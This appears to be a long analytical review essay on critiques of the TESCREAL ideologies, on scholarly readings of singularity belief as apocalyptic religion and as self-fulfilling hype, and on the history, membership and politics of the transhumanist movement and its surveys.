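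### Digital eugenics and a new institute

Torres (2025) extends this argument in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, writing that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of people to dominate others, while transhumanists want a new species to take over. In Torres's account, "digital eugenicists" go furthest and want to do without biology, perhaps by uploading human minds or by building separate AIs to succeed humanity. Torres's examples are OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who signed up with a start-up to have his brain preserved for uploading, and a 2025 symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor". The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think a future without humans would be better, though nobody has counted them.

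Torres also argues that an uploaded mind would not be you. A computer could run two copies of the same upload, one in France and one in China, but a person can't be in two places at once, so neither copy is the original person. This objection is strong against copying a brain but weaker against More's gradual replacement of neurons, which never produces a second copy. A defender of gradual replacement would still have to explain why the finished machine could not be copied later.

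The word "eugenics" now covers forced sterilisation, parents' choices about their children's genes, mind uploading and the building of autonomous AIs, and this breadth makes it less useful as an explanation. Torres opens the essay with Thiel, who wants an immortal body and told his interviewer that he did not want to become "just a computer program". By Torres's own account, then, Thiel is not a digital eugenicist.

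In November 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) announced plans for an institute to oppose these ideologies. The institute had no name or website yet, and Torres was asking readers for funding. Torres hoped to influence young progressives who had just won seats in Congress. In the same essay, Torres defines longtermism more bluntly than at the Truthdig event, calling it "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism" on a utilitarian foundation, although Torres had earlier said that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian.

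### People who share premises and disagree about what to do

The most detailed reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan thinks the label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take elections and free speech for granted.

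Brennan argues that the critics mistake the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres had addressed part of this objection a year earlier, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by arguing that "doomers" and "accelerationists" share a worldview despite their disagreements. At the Truthdig event, Torres added that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Yudkowsky's remark about predictions and values in the 2026 debate with More supports this. The critics therefore have a good answer about the leading figures, but it doesn't cover the effective altruists Brennan has in mind, who never accepted the worldview.

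It also creates a problem for the causal claim. If the same values lead Andreessen to want AGI quickly and Yudkowsky to want a treaty that allows the bombing of data centres, those values alone can't explain why companies build it. Something else must explain the difference, such as how dangerous they think AGI is, a desire for profit or fear that a rival will build it first. The critics can answer that the warnings still drew talent and money into the field, but that would be blaming the doomers for a side effect of their warnings.

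Brennan and Torres also disagree about how dangerous the ideas are. Torres asks what could be ruled out if the end is paradise, and points to thought experiments such as Yudkowsky's, in which torturing one person for fifty years is better than letting an unimaginable number of people get specks in their eyes. Brennan answers that moral philosophy is full of repugnant examples and that hardly anybody acts on them. Most of what Torres objects to, such as raising funds and talking to governments, is what every social movement does, and Torres's planned institute would do both. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which would be hard to enforce without some threat of force.

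Gebru and Brennan give conflicting evidence about why people worry about AI. Gebru recalls hearing, more than ten years before the 2023 event, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence should outweigh everything else because so many people might live in the future. Brennan says that no significant number of people reason this way, because those who worry about AI mostly expect it within decades and think the danger is large. Both could be right about the people they have met. Those who expect AGI soon disagree with the critics mostly about facts, since anyone who thought AI might kill everybody within thirty years would make it a high priority even without accepting longtermism.

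James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a technoprogressive think tank, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the thesis from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. They were still contesting the acronym in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which also discussed an alternative to "bourgeois futurism". "Conspiracy theory" is too strong for the 2024 paper, which relies on published writings and reported donations and acknowledges that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies. But Torres's later, blunter account defines the worldview as libertarian, which leaves out technoprogressives like Hughes.

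### What would settle the causal claim

The overlap among leading figures is well documented, and so is Huxley's part in both eugenics and transhumanism. The replies refute the idea that all seven groups hold one doctrine. The case for well-scoped systems depends on engineering and on the harms, regardless of anyone's ideology. The evidence that the ideologies caused the race is suggestive but thin.

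Commerce is the obvious rival explanation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The press reported that definition in December 2024, nine years after OpenAI's founding, so it is better evidence of what keeps the race going than of what started it. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which does not answer the point about the other strands.

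The founders' early statements would be better evidence than either side's theory. Torres quotes a *New York Times* profile according to which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke enthusiastically to a friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* one night in 2007 and said that the singularity could come in their lifetimes. Anthropic was founded fourteen years later, so he can't have said this to impress its investors. The remark shows that the idea reached him early, but it doesn't show that he founded the company because of it. Torres read the same book at about the same time and also came to believe that superintelligence was inevitable, but became a critic.

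The best evidence of whether the ideology motivated AGI founders would be letters, diaries and first pitches to investors that explain why they chose AGI over other work and date from before there was money in it. Public promises of utopia are weaker evidence because they also attract staff and capital. Historians could also look at founders who had no contact with the ideology's followers. If they set out to build AGI at about the same time for other reasons, the race would probably have happened without the ideology, even if some of the people who started it sincerely believed in it.

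## Two scholarly accounts of singularity belief, as religion and as promise

Besides the critics who ask whether belief in the singularity started the race to AGI, two groups of scholars have studied what kind of belief it is. Scholars of religion compare it with the expectation that God will soon remake the world. Sociologists of technology treat it as a promise and study how promises attract money and people. Both groups can do most of their work without deciding whether a singularity will happen.

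### The singularity as a coming kingdom

Millennialism is named after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but the transformation millennialists expect need not involve a god. In 2012 James Hughes, the technoprogressive who later attacked the TESCREAL thesis, sketched a history of millennialism from American Adventists to Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a socialist novel in which the whole human species improves after capitalism ends.

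Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison with AI in detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in this world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect purified bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular science books, above all those of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that both the religious and the popular science writers thought the change was near and inevitable.

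| Element | Early Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| Imminent break | God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Technology will inevitably produce a singularity within decades |
| New world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
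| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies at first, then software that can run in many copies |

Moravec and Kurzweil even expect a resurrection. They think a person's identity lies in a neural pattern, so a sufficiently exact simulation of a dead person would be as good as the original. Kurzweil's own words partly support Geraci's religious reading, since he has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. Other authors fit the pattern less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream in current talk about AI, that technology will repair a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from matter.

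Geraci thinks that Western authors took this pattern from the religious culture around them, which is a stronger claim than saying the two are similar. He supports it by comparing the West with Japan. In Shinto, both natural and man-made objects can have sacred power, and Shinto priests often performed rituals for the first industrial robots in Japanese factories. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese culture could therefore give robots a religious meaning without promising an escape from the body, which suggests that robotics does not have to inspire apocalyptic beliefs. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci describes the research on Japan as tentative.

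Hughes added the idea of the elect, the few who are saved. He wrote that most Singularitarians expect to be among the well-connected people who merge with superintelligence while others are left behind. In his view, Moravec expressed this most openly, warning that any being too slow to match those around it "is likely to be eaten". Cole-Turner's *The Singularity and the Rapture* makes a related comparison with popular American evangelical writers such as Hal Lindsey. These writers describe an end times in which Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else on Earth.

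Hughes called Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute "messianic". He saw them as a small, almost monastic group trying to build a godlike machine to protect humanity from hostile ones, which he considered magical thinking. The description fits the institute of 2012 better than it fits Yudkowsky today, who predicts human extinction with no chosen few who survive. Hughes also had a quarrel with the people he was describing. By his own account, libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed the left off the WTA's board in 2009.

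### What Singularitarians reply, and what a resemblance proves

Many Singularitarians resent the comparison. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011) called the singularity the opposite of religion because it depends on confidence in human powers, not faith in supernatural ones. Hughes quotes a longer reply that somebody, presumably a Singularitarian, added to Wikipedia. According to this reply, the singularity would be a natural event that people cause, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, unbelievers face no revenge, and the belief is based on evidence.

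Some of these differences are real. Good's argument has premises that a critic can attack, and Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. The claim of uncertainty fits Kurzweil less well, since he names a year and insists his trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes compares this to religious prophecy, in which history follows its course whatever people do. Whether the belief is open to evidence therefore depends on the believer. A good test is whether someone says in advance what evidence would change their mind, and changes it if that evidence appears.

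Farman objects to the religious reading for another reason, arguing that people who treat transhumanism as Christian salvation in disguise overlook the new technologies, philosophies and ideas of the self that come with it. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki makes a looser comparison. He studied Mormon transhumanists, a religious minority in a mostly secular movement, and says that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme". Both include attempts to raise the dead and the conviction that humans can become gods, and some Mormons noticed these similarities and built on them. Bialecki's claim is easier to defend than Geraci's because two belief systems can be similar without one having come from the other.

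A prediction could match the Book of Revelation perfectly and still be true. In the early 1930s, a warning that a single bomb could destroy a city would have sounded apocalyptic, but it would have been correct. The comfort some people take in the idea that a machine can design a better machine has no bearing on whether computers can do it.

In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci considers whether the likeness to religion should count against the prediction. He points out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, which he treats as a reason to doubt the latest ones. But he grants that Moravec and Kurzweil can cite measurable technical progress, which earlier prophets could not. He then objects that extrapolation can't foresee surprises and ignores economic limits, and that exponential growth can't continue forever. These objections are reasonable, but none of them depends on the likeness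 to religion. Geraci also wrote that Moravec's vision looked hardly closer than it had in the 1980s. AI has advanced enormously since 2018, although nobody has uploaded a human mind.

The poor record of apocalyptic predictions is still a reason for caution about the singularity. The singularity seems much less credible when compared with dated prophecies of the end of the world than with earlier extrapolations of computing power, so the strength of that reason depends on the comparison. The record is also biased about extinction, because nobody would be left to count a correct prediction. The resemblance to apocalyptic prophecy does justify checking singularity forecasts more closely for wishful thinking, especially when a forecast offers its author a way to avoid dying.

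### How a promise can help to make itself true

The sociology of expectations developed within science and technology studies in the mid-to-late 1990s. In *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey (2025) explains that the field studies the effects of predictions rather than making them. For this doctoral dissertation, Jeffrey interviewed transhumanists about the future they expected, and engineers, scientists and innovators about whether such visions affected their work. Jeffrey argues that transhumanism is flexible enough for very different people to mobilise together, but that this flexibility also divides them.

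The basic mechanism goes like this:

1. Somebody credible predicts that a technology will reach a certain level by a certain time.
2. Investors, managers and officials begin to plan for it, partly because they are afraid of being late.
3. Their money pays for staff and equipment, and ambitious people move into the field.
4. The extra effort produces results sooner than they would otherwise have come.
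5. The results make the prediction more credible, which brings in more money.

The standard example is Moore's law. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then research manager at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the complexity of computer chips was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. It did for decades. In a passage posted online in 2009, Cornelis Disco and Barend van der Meulen argue that chip-making techniques cannot explain why the prediction held so well. People in industry, science and government judged their own progress and one another's by the law, and worked towards the values it predicted.

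A firm would do this to avoid falling behind its rivals. If the industry doubles the number of components on a chip every two years, chips will have 32 times as many after ten years. A firm that takes three years over each doubling will reach only about ten times as many, so its chips will have about a third as many components as its rivals'. A firm that believes the others will keep pace will therefore try to do the same without being ordered to, and if all the firms believe this about one another, they will all try to keep pace.

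Mollick (2006) describes a loop in which predictions made with Moore's law become production goals, and firms that meet those goals make the law look more reliable. Moore took a similar view. In an interview quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he said that he grew more comfortable with the law's name when it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* concludes more generally that innovators have to keep technical progress credibly in line with their earlier promises.

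Belief was not the only cause of the improvement in chips, however. Expecting a bank to fail can be enough to ruin it, but expecting smaller transistors can at most speed up what physics already allows. Competition would have pushed firms to improve their chips even if Moore had never published anything. Van Gerven asks whether the improvement was inevitable, and Mollick finds the more glowing statements about the law "curiously out of place". Nobody can rerun the industry's history without the prediction, so it's hard to say how much difference it made.

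AGI also differs from Moore's law because engineers can count the transistors on a chip to see whether they are on schedule, but they have no agreed measure of how close they are to AGI.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that this vagueness helps the people who promise AGI. Ordinary hype grows around a product and collapses when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so the promise is nearly impossible to check in the present and the excitement can last for many years.

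To show this, Belsunces Gonçalves collected public statements and documents from leading figures in AGI and sorted the uncertainties in them into nine areas. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

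The main finding is that uncertainty attracts investment as well as deterring it. When a technology with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, doesn't work, the failure is obvious. AGI might do almost anything, so its promoters can recover from a disappointment by promising something else. This suits venture capitalists, who accept a high risk of failure for a chance of enormous growth. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, although researchers still disagreed about what AGI was. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, investors even encourage founders to overpromise.

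Fear helps as much as hope does, because warnings of extinction create urgency and make the people who issue them look like responsible guardians. The warnings can also create a market. Altman has warned of the dangers of AGI while running a company that is trying to build it, and another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers a digital identity system for the age of AI.

The statements are real and often striking, but Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't explain how they were chosen, so they can't show how common such talk is. The paper also includes no evidence from investors about why they invested, which its causal claim needs. Belsunces Gonçalves also makes a mistake about 2023, placing an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate, but dating the letter to March and the testimony to May.

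The examples also fit the idea of an undefined future rather badly. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. Amodei said in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, or much later, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. People will be able to check these dates fairly soon if the forecasters say what would count as AGI. The promises are vague mostly in their definitions and much less in their dates.

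### Two essays by heads of AI companies

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines a much smaller sample much more closely. It compares two essays that appeared on their authors' websites within weeks of each other in autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten thousand words long, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. Barkett studies how the essays' wording and omissions build a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared public vision of a desirable future that technology will bring, and finds four rhetorical moves in both.

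Amodei and Altman both begin by exempting themselves from the usual criticism of AI hype. Amodei says he dislikes company leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and calls such thinking dangerous and "quasi-religious". He then predicts the cure of most cancers, a doubled human lifespan and perhaps the lasting triumph of liberal democracy. Altman does it in a single sentence about risk, which he ends by saying that the benefits are too great to pass up.

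They also make AGI look like the next stage of history. Altman describes a progression from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, as if nobody had chosen this direction. He uses three words, "deep learning worked", to sum up decades of competing research programmes and investment decisions.

Barkett argues that when Altman and Amodei admit a problem, they don't let it affect their conclusions. Altman mentions that people will lose jobs, then observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Finally, both men imply that their companies are indispensable. They describe a future that depends on what their companies are building, but leave out competitors, revenue and investors. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice in his essay.

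Barkett concludes that the similarity reflects the two companies' position, because rivals with such different leaders had good reasons to sound different. Most of the close reading holds up when checked against the essays. Barkett treats Amodei's caveats less fairly, seeing them mainly as a way to make optimism look like calculation. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. His main estimate is that AI will make biology about ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress take 5 to 10. He is open to much higher figures but doesn't adopt them, so the limits seem to have affected his forecast.

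The claim about the companies' position is harder to support with two essays. Barkett accepts that imitation, coordination or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, and that the study can't show whether readers were persuaded. No other company is in quite the same position, which Barkett calls "itself informative", but without a comparison the study can't show that the position caused the similarity. One useful test would be to look for an essay in the same style by someone who doesn't run a company. Finding one would suggest that the moves are common in optimistic writing generally.

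### True promises and false ones

The main objection to the sociology of expectations is that it describes true and false promises in the same way, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Everything Barkett says about Altman's wording would be right whether AGI arrives in 2030 and cures most diseases or never arrives.

Its practitioners reply that they are asking a different question. Jeffrey argues that visions of the future, however speculative, deserve study because they affect research priorities and funding now. Barkett's point is that the visions of two executives, Altman and Amodei, are no substitute for wider public deliberation, not that the two men are wrong. Barkett wants institutions in which outsiders can challenge them.

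This is a fair division of labour as long as the sociologists keep to it. Belsunces Gonçalves departs from it by writing that AGI is not technically feasible. The paper cites several sceptics, as well as two researchers who think that language models already are AGI, but a study of what executives say can't settle the question. Another of the paper's main criticisms is that fear of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, but attention to extinction isn't a distraction if the danger is real.

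Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept the sociologists' point without giving up on forecasting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a public policy research organisation, they say that one limit of AGI forecasts is that forecasts shape what they predict. But they also think some of the evidence has real predictive value, and they point to trends in computing power, the regular improvement of models with scale, and the money that informed investors are willing to risk.

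The improvement with scale is the hardest of these to attribute to hype, because a promise can raise money for a larger model but can't make that model perform better. The investment is weaker evidence, because investors may have put in money after hearing the same forecasts that AGI is coming soon. If forecasters then treat that money as a sign that AGI is near, they are partly counting their own prediction twice.

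### Belief or interest

The two readings differ most over why people promote the singularity. On the religious reading, people who are unhappy with bodies that age and die believe a prediction that offers a way out, and then try to make it come true. The sociology of expectations can explain the promotion even if the promoters don't believe the prediction, because an investor who privately doubts that AGI is near can still profit by funding it if other investors will pay more for the company later. Belsunces Gonçalves partly combines the two readings, arguing that deep hype serves financial interests but also produces a shared belief "not unlike faith".

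The simplest form of the interest account is that executives write such essays to support their companies' value and keep regulators friendly. Barkett calls this "not wrong" but incomplete, because the essays also help create the role of trusted steward of humanity's future, and an executive in that role gains new interests in defending it. This effect is plausible but would be hard to detect in the text of an essay.

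Moravec published his argument for mind uploading in 1978 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine, long before AGI companies could raise billions, which suggests that he believed it. But researchers didn't need to share his belief to do ordinary work in the field. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 percent had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, though they didn't necessarily believe what they read.

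Belsunces Gonçalves says that executives' shifting dates often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates with the funding rounds. That comparison would help distinguish self-interest from sincere belief. If self-interest mainly drives the predictions, they should get bolder when a company needs money, whereas believers should keep to their dates even when doing so hurts them. The essays alone aren't enough to tell, because a sincere believer or a calculating executive could have written either one.

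## When the movement formed, how large it was and what its members believed

Surviving dated evidence shows that the transhumanist movement emerged around 1990. The claim that it emerged around 2000 is roughly right only for its main membership body. So few people joined a transhumanist organisation that its own surveys reached a sizeable share of them, though people can believe in a singularity, or raise money by promising one, without joining anything.

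### From FM-2030 to the Extropy Institute

The futurist FM-2030 had followers long before anyone used "transhumanism" in its modern sense. In the 1960s, while teaching at New York's New School for Social Research, he gathered a circle of optimists called the UpWingers, a name that placed them beyond both left and right. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, describes FM-2030's programme as automated work, direct electronic democracy and a world government. By 1989 FM-2030 had also listed signs of being transhuman, including plastic surgery, constant travel, androgyny and a lack of religious belief. Bostrom remarks that nobody satisfactorily explained why such traits would bring someone closer to posthumanity. FM-2030 also thought that many transhumans did not know they were transhuman, so he was describing a type of person more than recruiting members.

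Many other futurist groups appeared in the 1970s and 1980s, but each tended to have one interest, such as cryonics, life extension or space colonies. Bostrom says they were often isolated from one another and had no unified worldview.

Max More and Tom Bell, graduate students at the University of Southern California, brought these interests together in the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. According to MacFarlane, it ran to 17 print issues before it moved online in 1997. More published his definition of transhumanism in the magazine in 1990. The mailing list followed in 1991, and the Extropy Institute became a California non-profit on 10 May 1992.

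The institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, with Hans Moravec as the main speaker. It held four more by 2001. The journalist Ed Regis attended the 1994 conference and wrote an article for *Wired* that made the group much better known. In 1996 the writer Paulina Borsook debated More on *Wired*'s website and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. By then transhumanists were also forming groups in Europe, such as Aleph in Sweden. The Extropy Institute closed in late 2006, officially because it had achieved its main aim of developing the philosophy and starting a debate about improving the human condition.

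### What the WTA's founders wanted to change

Bostrom and Pearce wanted academic respect and an association for transhumanists of every political persuasion. Hughes adds that many sympathisers disliked the Extropians' manners. Members of the mailing list often attacked anyone who disagreed, and some women left because of what they saw as an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. European transhumanists were also less keen on anarcho-capitalism, the view that markets could replace the state. One, reviewing a European conference in 1999, was pleased that the first speaker was a "bleeding heart humanist socialist".

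The WTA's two founding documents were a short Transhumanist Declaration and a much longer list of Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ). More than fifty people commented on drafts of the FAQ, and Bostrom (2003) later revised it. Hughes compares these documents with More's Extropian Principles and finds several breaks:

- **Danger.** More's principles called for "dynamic optimism". In the Declaration, the WTA's authors wrote that it would be tragic if technophobia blocked the benefits of technology, but also if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life.
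- **Government.** More favoured "spontaneous order", meaning voluntary and decentralised cooperation. The WTA's authors wanted public debate and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented".
- **Whose welfare counts.** More stressed self-transformation. The WTA's authors committed themselves to the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and any artificial minds.

The FAQ's answer on inequality departs furthest from Extropian politics. It concedes that at first only the rich might be able to afford intelligence enhancement, which would make them smarter and even richer. The FAQ opposes a ban, but suggests that a society that found this inequality unacceptable could redistribute wealth through taxes and even offer genetic enhancement through social security. Hughes calls the admission startling. It is less radical than it sounds, because the FAQ lets each society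 decide how much to redistribute, so a libertarian could accept the document and vote against the taxes.

Hughes, a democratic socialist who went on to run the WTA, is not a neutral witness. He wrote that Extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe, but a later reader of the 1996 archive found a great deal of discussion of existential risk. Max More also contributed to the WTA's documents, and in 2000 he replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle that favours the rule of law. After that, the two groups' official statements were closer to each other than their members' politics were.

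### Reorganisation and growth

The WTA was a loose network until 2001, when Bostrom, Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker met to reorganise it. It elected Hughes as secretary, adopted a constitution and incorporated in Connecticut. In March 2002 Hughes reported 1,500 "basic members" and said people were organising local groups in two dozen cities. After a tense start, the Extropy Institute became an affiliate, along with about a dozen other groups.

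In 2000 Hughes revealed that one site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites carried neo-Nazi propaganda and called for coercive eugenics. Most people on the ring's email list abhorred Nazism but disagreed about whether to exclude the site, partly because some wanted every self-described transhumanist to have a say. The ring's owner refused to remove it and shut down the ring instead. In early 2002 the WTA voted that organisations that preached racial supremacy were not transhumanist and could not become affiliates.

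Bostrom put the WTA's membership at about 3,000 in 2005, spread over more than 100 countries. The usual figure for 2007 is about 5,000. If these totals include basic members, they count everyone who signed up, and far fewer may have been active. About 45 percent of members lived in the United States, so the other countries had about 1,650 members between them in 2005, or fewer than 17 each on average. The WTA renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

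### 1988, 1998 or the early 2000s

MacFarlane's date of the early-to-mid 1990s for the start of the movement fits the evidence best. 1988 is a little too early, because although *Extropy* had readers, More had not yet defined transhumanism and readers had no forum to meet in. By 1994 they had a definition, a busy mailing list, an institute and a conference, and people abroad were starting their own groups.

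The World Transhumanist Association (WTA), founded in 1998, was the first body intended to represent all transhumanists, which is the argument for dating the movement to that year. But its founders set out to broaden and reform something that already existed. They drew on people from the Extropians' circle, and several leading Extropians helped write the founding documents.

The case for dating the movement to the early 2000s is stronger than the organisational history suggests. The definition MacFarlane uses requires clear opponents, and the first specific one in his history dates from 2004. But Hughes describes how, in 2001, Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, an Extropian political action committee meant to defend new technologies against "neo-Luddites". Its opponents included Greenpeace, the Green party and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about the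 dangers of those technologies. The WTA was adopting its constitution at about the same time, and Yudkowsky had published *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000. Someone who requires named opponents and a formal membership could therefore reasonably date the movement to about 2001.

But this argument relies too heavily on its definition of a movement. The Extropians of 1994 already had a creed, a name for themselves and an institute to promote their ideas, and it would be odd to say they became a movement only when they drew up a list of enemies. The best reading is that transhumanism emerged in the early 1990s and became an international membership organisation between 1998 and 2002. Someone who first encountered it through the WTA could easily mistake this later development for the movement's beginning.

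People close to the WTA disagree about basic dates. Hughes wrote in 2002 that Bostrom had organised it in 1997 and that the first drafts of its documents appeared in 1999. Bostrom says it was founded in early 1998. The WTA's own account, quoted in the blog post *Give me that new time "religion"* (2007), dates the association and the Declaration to 1998 and the FAQ to 1999. Dated drafts and emails would settle these details but hardly affect the larger question.

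*Extropy*'s subscriber lists and the missing early messages from the mailing list would matter more, because they would show when scattered readers became a network of people who knew and argued with one another. So would the WTA's membership database, which would show how many of its first members had been Extropians. If most of them came from elsewhere, that would be evidence that the movement began anew around 2000 rather than reorganised.

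### Mostly men, mostly secular and divided over politics

The WTA changed the movement's politics far more than its sex ratio. Hughes reports a poll of Extropians from February and March 2002 in which more than 80 percent were men and more than half were under 30. Some 56 percent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 percent chose other political positions, most of which also involve a very small state.

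The WTA's own figures look very different. Hughes (2006) published the results of its 2003 and 2005 surveys in *Politics of the WTA*, a post to the Extropians' later mailing list, to answer people who called the association socialist.

| Political position | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist, including libertarian socialists | 14% | 17% |
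| Progressive, Green, social democrat or similar | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| "Upwinger" or advocate of a future system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

The socialists were a minority, as Hughes said. His critics were also partly right, because the left as a whole outnumbered the libertarians by 38 percent to 22 percent in 2005. The size of each camp depends on how one classifies the ambiguous labels. The libertarian share falls to 15 percent without European liberals, who may not be libertarians in the American sense.

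Later surveys found the same division. In July 2012 the transhumanist organisation Terasem Movement paid for an online survey, which drew 818 responses in nine days. Pellissier, who organised the survey, reported in *Transhumanists* (2012) that 33 percent of respondents were liberals, 27 percent libertarians, 17 percent socialists and 4 percent Marxists. He found respondents alike in almost everything except politics, where a "wide schism" separated those who favoured government from those who opposed it.

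The division concerns what should happen if the technology works. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) says that technoprogressives look to public policy to secure everyone a decent living once most jobs have gone. He accuses libertarians such as Peter Thiel of treating inequality and climate change as irrelevant because the singularity will solve them. This is an opponent's summary of the libertarian position, and the Extropians themselves argued that free markets produce innovation and that the state gets in the way. By 2009 the dispute had reached the WTA's board.

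The labels overlap despite the quarrel. In 2013 the IEET, the think tank that Hughes directs, surveyed its readers and received more than 400 responses. Nearly half called themselves technoprogressives, a label that began as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism, yet 13 percent of those technoprogressives also chose "libertarian". Because respondents could choose several labels, the IEET's percentages can't be compared directly with the WTA's.

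About nine in ten respondents were men in the WTA's third survey, in Terasem's survey and among the IEET's technoprogressive respondents. Any changes the WTA's founders made to the tone of debate did not attract many more women. In Terasem's survey, 85 percent of respondents were white, as were 91 percent of the technoprogressives.

*The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports that 62 percent of WTA respondents were secular and 24 percent were religious or spiritual. In Terasem's survey, 81 percent said they were not religious. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since the WTA let people call themselves "spiritual", and 6 percent did, whereas Terasem asked about their religion or belief system.

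The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members at the end of 2010. All of them supported the Transhumanist Declaration, and 77 percent were theists, which contradicts the argument of some WTA members that nobody could be both a theist and a transhumanist.

WTA members agreed much more about technology. In 2005, 92 percent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80 percent said the same about living for hundreds of years or longer. 78 percent would consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. Hughes proposed using the ten most popular statements as a test of whether someone is a transhumanist and found that 96 percent of the respondents agreed with at least half of them. The high figure is unsurprising, because he had picked the statements for their popularity with these same people. One of them, about embracing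 new technology instead of banning it, also repeats the Declaration almost word for word.

More than 1,100 members responded to the two surveys, which Hughes dates in this paper to 2004 and 2005. That is a good response from an association of about 3,000, though the total may include some people twice if they answered both surveys. The members who responded were probably more committed than those who didn't.

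### Why a third expected one thing and more than half another

The surveys seem to conflict over the singularity, but their organisers asked very different questions. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a critic of the movement reported that almost a third of respondents to the WTA's third survey expected an abrupt change by 2040. Four years later, more than half of Terasem's respondents predicted a singularity.

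| Survey | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians, 2002 | When will "the next major breakthrough or shakeup" reshape humanity's future? | Average answer 2017; 21% expected no such event |
| WTA, released January 2008 | Emerging technologies will cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" | Almost a third agreed |
| Terasem, 2012 | What do you predict in the next 50–100 years? | 56.5% chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" |
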